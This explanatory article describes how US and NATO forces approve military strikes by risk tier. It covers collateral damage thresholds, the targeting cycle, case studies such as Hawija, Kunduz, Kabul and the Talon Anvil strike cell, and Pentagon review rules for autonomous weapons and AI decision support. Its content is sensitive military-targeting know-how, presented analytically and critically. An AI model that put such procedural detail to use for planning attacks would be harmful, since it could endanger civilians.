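# Risk-tiered approval of AI-supported military strikes and other high-stakes decisions

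## How a strike is proposed, checked and approved

Under risk-tiered approval, the more harm an action might do, the more senior the person who must permit it. Armed forces use this system for air and missile strikes. Staff officers estimate the danger a proposed strike poses to civilians, and their estimate determines who must approve it. Versions of the system also exist in nuclear launch, public services and the supervision of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human help. In recent years, AI software has begun to supply some of the recommendations that military approvers act on.

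Company payments can illustrate the parts of an approval system. Suppose a clerk may pay any invoice up to $10,000. A larger payment waits until the finance director also signs, and one above $1 million waits for the board. Each of these waits is an approval gate, a point at which an action stops until a named role permits it. The payment bands are risk tiers, which are classes of decisions with similar expected harm and the same required level of approval. Sending a $40,000 invoice to the director is escalation, which means passing a decision to a more senior role because it exceeds a threshold. If the director lets the clerk approve payments up to $50,000, that is delegation, which gives a more junior role the power to approve at that tier. Even under the original limits, forged invoices can get through. Because the system sorts payments by size, a forged invoice for $9,000 is paid without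 the director seeing it. One for $40,000 is also paid if the director signs without looking.

In a military strike, an estimate of collateral damage takes the place of the sum of money. Collateral damage is the unintended harm an attack does to civilians and their property. The person who can approve a particular strike is called the target engagement authority. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) allows a commander with this power to delegate it to subordinates, if the rules permit, after considering the kind of target, the level of risk, the weapon and the expected collateral damage.

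The levels of approval are clearest in the edition that this one replaced, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016). The North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, authorised a level of collateral damage for each operation. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe passed that level to the joint force commander but could hold back some of the authority. The joint force commander could approve targets within the limit and set lower limits for the component commanders. Targets above the limit had to go to the Supreme Allied Commander and ultimately to the Council. Member governments could also set their own limits, and a national representative referred anything beyond them to the home government. The US chain of approval also ends with civilians. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a target whose expected collateral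 damage exceeds the regional command's criteria goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

### The targeting cycle

The US and NATO manuals both divide the work into six phases, and staffs can run some of them in parallel. This section illustrates the phases with an invented target, a warehouse that stands 80 metres from a clinic and may hold enemy missiles.

In phase one, the joint force commander, who is in charge of the whole operation, states the objectives and issues targeting guidance. The guidance covers priorities, the criteria for identifying targets, the actions that forces may take, and who else, if anyone, may validate targets or approve the target list. Many of the checks are therefore in place before anyone has noticed the warehouse.

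In phase two, target development, intelligence analysts study the enemy as a set of connected systems. A missile force needs launchers, fuel, storage, communications and roads, and the analysts find that the warehouse may be part of the storage. A target developer opens an electronic folder on the warehouse and records what it is, where it is, what it does and why that matters. The building joins the list of candidates only if its folder meets the command's quality standards, so the developer can stop a weak proposal early by not passing it on.

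The intelligence staff can also block a strike through the no-strike list, a database they maintain of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Under the US rules, a commander cannot lawfully authorise a strike on a listed place until it is removed from the list. The clinic should be listed, but if nobody has entered it, or the entry gives the wrong location, the list won't protect it and the later checks will have to.

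Staff then vet the target by checking the intelligence in its folder, and validate it by checking that it is lawful and fits the commander's orders. If the warehouse passes, it moves to the joint target list, or to a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. The air, land and naval components nominate targets from both lists, and the staff rank the nominations. A draft ranking may include more targets than the force can attack in the period.

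Phase three, capabilities analysis, involves two specialists whose work is hard to separate. The weapons planner calculates what kind of weapon, and how many, would do the intended damage, using models that account for the target's size, shape and hardness and the weapon's release altitude, range and angle of fall. The collateral damage analyst, who normally needs certification, produces the collateral damage estimate, which the US military grades in five levels. NATO has no estimation method of its own and uses the American one. Some operations have also had a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. If a large bomb would reach the clinic, the two specialists can try a smaller one, another method of attack or an hour when the clinic is shut.

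Neither specialist can forbid the strike, but the estimate helps determine which commander decides on it. Switching to a smaller bomb can move the strike into a tier that a more junior commander may approve. This is appropriate because the smaller bomb does less harm, but a wrong estimate can send the decision to the wrong commander.

In phase four, the commander decides on the draft list, which is ranked and includes the warehouse as one entry. The commander can approve the list, reject it or approve it with changes, and can cancel an individual attack if the staff have found no way to reduce the collateral damage. Target developers condense each folder into a brief, and planners normally present the commander with a summary of the resulting plan. The board that coordinates targeting takes a broad view, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn it against getting too involved in tactical decisions.

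In phase five, units plan their missions and carry them out. Before an attack, they need positive identification, which is reasonable certainty that the object is the military target they believe it to be. NATO splits this into location and function, so the crew must have the right building, and the building must still store missiles. The people who carry out the attack also have the last chance to stop it, and should cancel or suspend it if they discover that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

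In phase six, assessment, staff estimate the damage to the target, how well the weapon performed and the actual collateral damage, and recommend whether to strike again. NATO's version includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. The results inform the next round of guidance and planning.

### Vetting, validation and the law

Vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target, such as whether a warehouse holds missiles. Validation checks whether the law, the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may use force) and the commander's objectives allow an attack on the warehouse if it does hold them.

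In the US system of 2018, vetting was optional. If a joint force commander asked for it, national intelligence agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency and the CIA, reviewed targets that carried a high risk of mischaracterisation or might have civilian uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued against vetting every target because it would strain the agencies and draw analysts away from the risky cases. Vetting was meant to make the risk and uncertainty clear, and an unfavourable answer did not bind the commander. This is a reasonable way to use scarce analysts if somebody picks the right targets to vet, but nobody would pick a target that looks ordinary only because its file is wrong.

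Under NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, intelligence staff vetted targets to make sure that each one performed the claimed function for the adversary. The 2021 edition dropped the term "vetting" because NATO considers vetting a national responsibility. It instead describes a task called quality control, in which intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the supporting intelligence and report their findings to whoever is validating the target.

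A board normally validates targets. In NATO, the joint force commander or a delegate chairs it, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. The legal adviser reviews targets from the start of the process and can ask for more intelligence, but the commander decides. NATO also requires formal records of decisions and advice, so there should be a record if a commander overrides a legal objection.

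The adviser checks the strike against three duties under the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians.

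None of these duties can be reduced to a number. A collateral damage estimate helps in assessing proportionality, but a strike can fall within a commander's approved limit and still be unlawful, and NATO expects the commander to judge each time whether the harm would be excessive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise rule out approving or escalating a strike on casualty figures alone. This is in some tension with the idea of tiers, which need a threshold that staff can apply quickly and consistently.

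Allies also read the law differently. When it is unclear whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, NATO's text presumes that it is not. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. It also objected to NATO's example of a hospital that keeps its protected status while housing an enemy command post and still treating patients. The US position is that military use removes that status, though the patients would still count in the proportionality judgement. Two boards could therefore read the same accurate folder in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

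### Targets that appear during operations

The warehouse is an example of deliberate targeting, in which staff plan attacks on targets they already know about, either for a set time or on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. These can be known targets that nobody had scheduled or unexpected ones, such as a missile launcher that drives out of the warehouse. The categories overlap because forces plan on-call attacks through deliberate targeting but normally carry them out through the dynamic procedure.

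That procedure has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The checks are concentrated in the fourth step, when staff validate the target, check the restrictions, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and obtain approval. The intelligence must meet the same general standards as for a planned target, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that the file may be less detailed. If one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, its crew may be able to complete every step themselves, with what the manual calls "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

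Time pressure is greatest with targets that pose an immediate danger or offer a valuable but fleeting opportunity. For these time-sensitive targets, the joint force commander may accept a higher risk to civilians, more readily in a major campaign against weapons of mass destruction than in a limited operation. The Joint Chiefs recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance and delegating authority to the command post with the best information, because referring decisions up the chain takes time. The drawback is that someone decides how much risk is acceptable before seeing the specific location.

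Some uses of force do not go through this kind of approval step. NATO's targeting procedures exclude close combat and do not limit self-defence.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or assesses options for a person who makes the decision. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) notes that militaries have used computerised aids for decades, for instance to detect objects in the sky or to work out how far an aircraft can fly on its fuel. Those older programs follow fixed rules and give the same answer to the same input. Newer ones extract patterns from large amounts of data, and users often cannot trace how the program reached its answer.

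Decision-support software can help to identify enemy forces, evaluate their vulnerabilities and calculate the effects of particular weapons. In the warehouse case, software could contribute to the folder, the choice of weapon and the collateral damage estimate. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary even of the word "support", because it implies that people decide better with the system than without it, but in many reported cases the human role seems to have shrunk.

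Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone activates it. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, place autonomous weapons only in the part of the targeting cycle where forces carry out the attack, whereas decision support can be used in several phases. An autonomous weapon that mistakes the clinic for the warehouse can strike the clinic without further human action, but the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person acts on it. In practice, the distinction can be unclear, depending on how a force uses the system.

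With decision support, the safeguard is the human approver, and it works only as well as the approver checks. In experiments, researchers have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can turn the human into a passive approver of whatever the system recommends. The force would then still have a formal approval step, but that step would stop very little.

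Any organisation that requires approval for an action, whether a strike or a bank payment, has to decide how to measure risk. A bank reads the sum off an invoice, while a targeting staff has to predict who will be near a warehouse at a given hour. The organisation also has to settle who decides at each level of risk, who can change the thresholds, what the approver can see, and whether there is time to check it.

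## Who could approve a strike, from 2001 to 2025

Between 2001 and 2025, US leaders repeatedly moved the power to approve strikes up and down the chain of command. Under the strictest rules a four-star general had to approve every bomb, while under the loosest a sergeant on shift could order an attack. Presidents also changed how certain commanders had to be that a strike would not harm civilians.

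### Afghanistan and the cost of waiting

Early in the war in Afghanistan in 2001, no aircraft could drop a bomb until the general in charge of Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, had approved it. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations at the time, describes the rule in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* By his account, the restrictions once led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, and several associates, and he suggests that people died as a result.

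The main argument against placing approval high in the chain of command is that a refusal or a late answer can also lead to deaths, but nobody investigates a strike that never happened. The argument is sound but limited, and this example relies on one general's memory. Nobody can determine what Omar's death would have changed.

Deptula's other example is weaker evidence that requiring a higher-ranking approver delays strikes. Planners told him in 2015 that some targets in Syria took more than 45 days to approve because the rules demanded complete certainty that a strike would cause no collateral damage. A junior officer bound by the same standard would also have had to wait. Requiring more certainty and requiring a higher-ranking approver both slow strikes, and complaints about "restrictive rules" tend not to distinguish between them.

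Junior people can also be more careful than their rules require. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, told the same magazine about escorting an army convoy in an F-16 in Afghanistan in 2010. Gunmen fired on the convoy from inside a town, and the right of self-defence allowed him to bomb the buildings. He and another pilot held back because they feared for the people nearby and the gunfire seemed to do little damage. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

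### The threshold of 30 in Iraq

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed permission from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike they thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for all of them, according to an assessment by the air war commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, reported in *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003).

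Marc Garlasco, who recommended targets for the Pentagon, remembered the threshold slightly differently. In Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*, he puts it at exactly 30 expected deaths, says 29 was "not a problem", and says requests went to either Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush. The same article quotes the journalist Andrew Cockburn, who called the higher approval "pretty much pro forma" and counted at least fifty requests and no refusals. Cockburn's figure also comes from Moseley, so it doesn't independently confirm Gordon's.

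Rumsfeld approved all 50 of the strike plans that reached him, out of about 20,000 strikes in the war. His approval may have been a rubber stamp, but planners who know what the secretary will reject have little reason to send it up. They can also adjust a strike until the estimate drops below the threshold. A Central Command official quoted by Human Rights Watch, in a passage reprinted in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said that the air force reviewed strikes for collateral damage "with excruciating pain". The 50 approvals can't settle how much checking took place without a count of the plans that staff dropped or redesigned before they reached Rumsfeld.

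Senior approval did not make the intelligence more accurate either. At the start of the war, Bush ordered an attack on Dora Farms, near Baghdad, where US intelligence reported that Saddam Hussein was in a bunker. According to Gordon, Moseley later concluded that the site had no bunker.

### Delegation in the war against Islamic State

When the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria began in 2014, approval for planned strikes was back at Central Command, in Florida. At the end of January 2015 that power passed to the coalition's commander in Kuwait, a lieutenant general. Central Command remained responsible for collecting and vetting the intelligence, according to the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), a Dutch commission of inquiry into a strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija. The commander in Kuwait therefore depended on checks organised from Florida when approving a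 target.

Central Command took longer to delegate approval of strikes that might kill civilians. By 2016 the coalition had given that authority to the commander of the task force or a deputy, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported. The coalition's spokesman called the change "incremental". A Pentagon spokesman said it made the force "faster and more agile" and left its targeting standards unchanged. Later in 2016, shortly before Barack Obama left office, commanders on the ground received still more authority to approve strikes, according to officials cited in Stars and Stripes (2021).

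The Pentagon's defence is only partly convincing. The estimation method and the written standards may well have stayed the same, but deciding how much risk to civilians is acceptable takes judgement, and someone else now made that judgement. A commander near the fighting has fresher information and also feels more pressure from the troops who want the strike.

Civilian deaths did rise. In one week of March 2017, US attacks killed around 50 people at a mosque in Syria, 40 in a Syrian school full of displaced families and more than 100 in a building in Mosul, according to ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation. The rise also coincided with heavy fighting in crowded cities, so delegation can't explain all of the increase, and no published figures separate the two causes.

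### Presidential rules outside war zones

Presidents wrote separate rules for strikes in countries that the United States did not treat as battlefields, such as Yemen and Somalia at various times. Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance of May 2013 required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Senior officials from several departments reviewed each proposed target, and the case went to the president if they disagreed or if the target was a US citizen.

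Donald Trump replaced this guidance in October 2017. Under the new rules, the president approved a plan for a whole country, and commanders could then approve individual strikes under that plan. Trump dropped the requirement of an imminent threat to Americans, which allowed strikes on lower-ranking fighters. Strikes still generally required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but some country plans required only "reasonable certainty" for adult men.

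Joe Biden suspended those rules in January 2021 and issued a replacement in October 2022. The new rules restored the near-certainty standard and required the president's approval before commanders could add a person to the list of targets. They did not cover Iraq and Syria, and strikes in self-defence remained exempt, including those in defence of partner forces. That exemption matters in a country like Somalia, where US troops work alongside a local army that is often under attack.

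Policy changed direction again after Trump returned to office in 2025. More than a dozen current and former national security officials, nearly all of them anonymous, told ProPublica that the administration had lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and widened the categories of people it could target. In Somalia, monitors recorded 21 US strikes and 189 deaths in 2024. In the first year of Trump's second term they recorded at least 125 strikes and as many as 359 deaths, so deaths per strike fell. An administration that wants more strikes will carry out more under almost any rules, so the increase in strikes is better evidence of policy as a whole than of the effect of the approval level.

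### Talon Anvil and the self-defence route

Every set of rules described so far allowed faster approval for strikes in self-defence, since troops under fire can't wait for a board to meet. A small US strike cell in Syria, code-named Talon Anvil, showed how broadly that exception could be used. The cell worked around the clock from 2014 to 2019, sometimes with fewer than 20 members. The New York Times revealed its existence in December 2021, based on accounts from four officials who had worked with it on hundreds of strikes.

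Planned strikes in Syria had to go through the full procedure for protecting civilians, while strikes in defence of ground troops went through a lighter one. Officials told the newspaper that the cell labelled many strikes as self-defence even when the targets were far from any fighting, according to Stars and Stripes. The highest-ranking enlisted Delta Force soldier on duty, often a sergeant, could order these strikes, according to The Week's account of the *NYT* reporting. Because the cell chose which strikes to label as self-defence, it also decided which ones could go ahead without higher approval.

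The sergeant could see drone video and had reports from Kurdish and other Syrian allies on the ground. Others who saw the same material often disagreed with the cell's interpretation. Air Force intelligence analysts argued with the cell over whether figures on the screen were fighters or children, some pilots refused to drop their bombs, and CIA officers complained to special operations leaders. Two sources told the Times that members of the cell turned drone cameras away just before impact, which would have deprived later investigators of evidence.

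Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who helped write a 2018 report on civilian casualties, told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose every year the cell operated. He put the rate at ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. Several current and former senior special operations officers denied widespread carelessness, and General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the campaign in 2016 and 2017, attributed the deaths to "the misfortunes of war".

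No public inquiry has examined the cell's work as a whole. After the Times reported that one of its strikes, in 2019, might have killed as many as 70 women and children, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a review of that attack. The reviewing officer, General Michael Garrett, concluded in 2022 that the ground commander had not broken the rules of engagement or the law of war, but criticised how the military had reported and investigated the deaths. The broader account of misuse therefore still depends on unnamed insiders, but it is specific, and the objections from pilots, analysts and CIA officers make it hard to dismiss as one person's grievance.

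### Hawija and the veto that rested on trust

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija where Islamic State built car bombs. The munitions inside went off, causing a far larger explosion. It destroyed 111 buildings around the target and another 25 in a residential area about 150 metres to the north, according to U.S. Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015). The Dutch commission counts at least 70 civilian deaths, and the Dutch peace organisation PAX's *Committee Sorgdrager* gives a toll of at least 85.

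A working group passed the target on 28 May, and a board validated it at 3 pm the next day. Three hours later the coalition's commander approved it and asked for an expedited strike. On 31 May two senior air officers cleared the attack for 2 June. The CIA had agreed, based on four human sources, that the site probably belonged to Islamic State, and had noted the risk to the adjacent neighbourhood.

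The staff nevertheless expected no civilian deaths. The US estimation method leaves out secondary explosions, which happen when an attack sets off material already at the target, because nobody can consistently measure or predict them. In their instruction on the method, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to keep the additional risk in mind. The omission hardly matters for an ordinary building, but secondary explosions are the main danger at a bomb factory, and the commander has to judge that risk without a calculation. The estimate of zero probably also affected who approved the strike. In mid-2015, Central Command still decided on strikes that might kill civilians, so a higher estimate should have sent this decision up a level.

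U.S. Army Central found that the attack was lawful and the staff had followed every procedure. The investigator checked 13 other recent attacks on bomb factories and found none with collateral damage that would have given warning of an explosion like this. The investigator still recommended that planners assume some secondary explosion whenever they attack a bomb factory.

The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija instead examined how the civilians came to die, and its conclusions were harsher. It found that intelligence agencies had failed to notice the large quantity of explosives, and that both militaries should have known that people lived as well as worked in the industrial zone and that refugees had added to their number. In the commission's judgement, the US commander knowingly took a risk by going ahead with limited intelligence and a residential district nearby. The two inquiries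 agree on most of the facts, which show that a staff can complete every required step and still leave the largest hazard out of the estimate.

A Dutch officer at the air operations centre in Qatar, known as the red card holder, could refuse any mission for Dutch aircraft that broke the law of war or the Dutch rules of engagement. But this officer could see very little of the intelligence, because the United States shared all of it only with its Five Eyes partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Dutch officers sometimes got to read over an American colleague's shoulder. One of them told the commission that "you could sometimes tell from their faces" what the Americans thought of a target.

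The red card holder also had no intelligence officer or lawyer in Qatar, although the United States had told its partners to bring both. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) reopened its inquiry and found an October 2014 message from a Dutch officer in Qatar who had to approve a strike without being allowed to see the collateral damage estimate, on the assumption that it was correct. That same month, the Dutch military intelligence service warned the chief of defence that officers in this position could not see the underlying data. Fixing this properly would have required dozens of extra staff, but the government had already promised parliament a limit on troop numbers. Dutch intelligence staff did not join the work in Qatar until May 2016.

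A better-equipped Dutch officer might not have stopped the attack. The Netherlands had no independent intelligence in Iraq at the time, so a Dutch analyst would not have known about the explosives either. But an analyst or a lawyer could have asked who lived in the industrial zone and what would happen if the factory's stock blew up. The Dutch made one change that the commission praised, moving the attack from nine in the evening to midnight.

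After the Hawija strike, the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" on the form that asked about suspected civilian casualties, for lack of "hard evidence", according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). The defence minister then gave parliament incomplete and incorrect information, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). The public learned of the Dutch role only in 2019. The ministry told the commission that it had overwritten a video of the damage, but the video was found at a Dutch air base in March 2025. By then the government had apologised. It also promised to seek written agreements with regular partners on civilian harm before it joins another coalition.

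### Kunduz and the list that never reached the aircraft

On 3 October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Doctors Without Borders had given US forces the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list, so several people had the crucial information before the attack.

A US special forces officer on the ground authorised the attack to support Afghan troops, who wanted to retake a building from the Taliban. The officer could see neither that building nor the hospital. The gunship's crew had taken off early for another emergency, without a full briefing or the no-strike list, and then the aircraft's data link failed. The coordinates the Afghans had supplied led the crew to an open field, so they looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description, which was the hospital. About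 a minute before opening fire, the crew sent the building's coordinates to a headquarters that held the no-strike list, but nobody there realised that they matched the hospital's.

Central Command released its investigation in April 2016 and attributed the mistake to human errors and equipment failures. It found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it did not call the attack a war crime because none of them knew they were firing on a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people. It said the attack lasted about half an hour, while ProPublica reported more than an hour. Doctors Without Borders telephoned US forces about 12 minutes after the firing began, and commanders took roughly another 15 minutes to understand what was happening.

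More senior approval would have helped at Kunduz only if the senior officer had checked the coordinates against the list, which a clerk or a computer could have done equally well in the minute available. The approver's rank mattered less than whether they had the list in front of them.

### Kabul and the wrong reading of good video

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members at the city's airport, and intelligence pointed to another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, the kind of car Ahmadi drove.

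The commander of a strike cell used delegated authority to approve what the military called a self-defence strike. This commander could see far more than the officer at Kunduz, because as many as six drones had followed the car for about eight hours. The cell watched Ahmadi, an aid worker, collect and deliver things, and mistook his errands for preparations for a bombing and containers of water for explosives.

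Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new evidence to an existing belief. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the strike, though Said thought someone who wasn't looking for it could easily miss it. He recommended that strike cells include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing view.

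That recommendation addresses the failure better than a higher approval threshold would have. A four-star general given the same footage and explanation by the same team might well have approved the strike. At Hawija the red card holder needed more information, whereas the approver of the Kabul strike had hours of video but heard no other interpretation of it.

### The civilian harm programme of 2022 and 2023

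The Kabul strike and a New York Times series on civilian deaths led Austin to approve the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response action plan in 2022. The plan built on a review that James Mattis had ordered as defense secretary during Trump's first term, and it was the Pentagon's first standard framework for reducing civilian harm. Around 200 people eventually worked on it, according to ProPublica, including about 30 at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was established in 2023 to coordinate the work.

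The first teams went to Central Command, Africa Command and the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the most sensitive raids and strikes. Before a campaign began, their advisers were to map where civilians lived and moved. They were also to check and update the no-strike list. After a strike, reports of civilian harm would trigger an assessment or an investigation, and the lessons would go into training. The plan also provided for "red teams" to question whether targets had been correctly identified, much as Said had recommended.

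None of these people could approve or forbid a strike. The programme kept the existing approval tiers and tried to give approvers better information. Someone assigned to map the population would have been useful at Hawija, as would a designated sceptic in Kabul. The programme could do less about a unit like Talon Anvil, because advice from headquarters makes little difference to a cell that labels its own strikes as self-defence and skips the procedure.

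Some commanders embraced the programme. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who worked at the centre, told ProPublica that Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered reviews of strikes that had gone wrong and used the findings to require changes. Critics argued that the law of war and the targeting process already protected civilians, and that more oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who had to adapt quickly. Deptula raised the same objection, but advisers who start work months before a campaign need not delay any single strike. The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, found that the military was still slow to compensate victims and that some of the new policies were hard for outsiders to monitor. Former officials believe the programme would have saved lives, but the Trump administration cut most of its posts in 2025,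 before anyone had measured its effect on casualties.

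## Approving the weapon before approving the strike, 2003 to 2026

A commander who approves a strike decides about one target or one list of targets. Armed forces also approve a new weapon before anyone uses it in combat. The officials who do this know nothing about future targets. They have to judge whether the weapon is reliable and whether its users will have enough control over it, because commanders may then use it hundreds of times without asking them again. Their judgement matters most for weapons that react too fast for a person to think about each shot.

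### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US air defence system that fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything it classifies as a threat unless the crew intervenes. The automatic mode is meant for ballistic missiles, which can leave a crew little time to respond.

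On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The Patriot crew sent a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because of a power failure on the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, believing they were acting in self-defence.

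The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry in 2004. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, to match what Iraq was known to have. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms. They also couldn't see the wider air traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A person approved the launch, but a minute was too short to find the worst mistake, which was already in the software.

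On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the launchers were on standby but the software was still in automatic mode. A headquarters told the crew to make the launchers ready. When they did, the system fired, although nobody had ordered a launch.

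The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so almost everything on the radar was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control, which helps only if they have the training and information to question the software's output. Laboratory studies of automation bias suggest that even trained people find this hard.

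### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Scharre also led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense first issued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) in November of that year. According to Lawfare, the directive only sets out when a system needs an extra review, and neither prohibits nor permits any specific type of weapon. Many people, including some inside the Pentagon, have nonetheless taken it for a ban. A revision in January 2023 expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to support the reviewers. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision turned a vague procedure into one that officials could follow, without adding major new limits on the weapons.

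The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) separates autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A drone sent to destroy a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because the formation is a specific group. A model of tank is not, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of that model it can find is autonomous.

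This distinction can become unclear during an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm launched at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the directive doesn't make clear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected.

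Unless an exemption applies, autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. A new version of an approved weapon needs the same approvals if changes in its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures put it outside the earlier approval. All three officials have to agree at each review.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
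|---|---|---|
| **Who approves** | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| **Human judgement** | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, training and doctrine allow it |
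| **Failures** | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in data, use and environment |
| **Testing** | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have covered those conditions and shown that staff can reprogram the system quickly |
| **Law** | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

At the development stage, the officials also verify that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its users intended. If it can't, it has to stop or request operator input before continuing. For systems that use AI, both reviews also cover the Pentagon's ethical principles, under which staff should understand the technology and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

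None of these requirements includes a number, whereas a casualty threshold for strikes at least lets a planner know when to ask someone more senior. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the three officials decide what is acceptable. The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is just as vague. According to Just Security, the US delegation told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. That is a fair reason not to fix one level for every weapon, but the vagueness also makes it hard for outsiders to say that a review reached the wrong answer.

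### Exemptions and the urgent waiver

The Department of Defense does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons or for systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. It also exempts autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and that an operator supervises them and can intervene. A similar exemption covers autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

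A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit the exemption for defending bases. There is a good argument for the exemption, since a missile defence is useless if it has to wait for permission, and these weapons stay close to what they protect. But the exemption relies on the operator's ability to intervene, and in 2003 the operators lacked the time and information to do so well. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review, and their controls must be clear to trained operators. However, they skip the two reviews in which three senior officials would have to ask whether the classification criteria were too broad.

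Whether a weapon is exempt also depends on how the force intends to use it. The Altius, a drone made by the US defence company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same drone could need two senior reviews or none, depending on which modes the force intends to use. The armed service that wants the weapon must document its initial judgement about whether the weapon is exempt. The working group advises on this only when asked. The service is classifying its own weapon, somewhat as the strike cell Talon Anvil labelled its own attacks as self-defence, but the written record and long development programme make a false label easier to catch.

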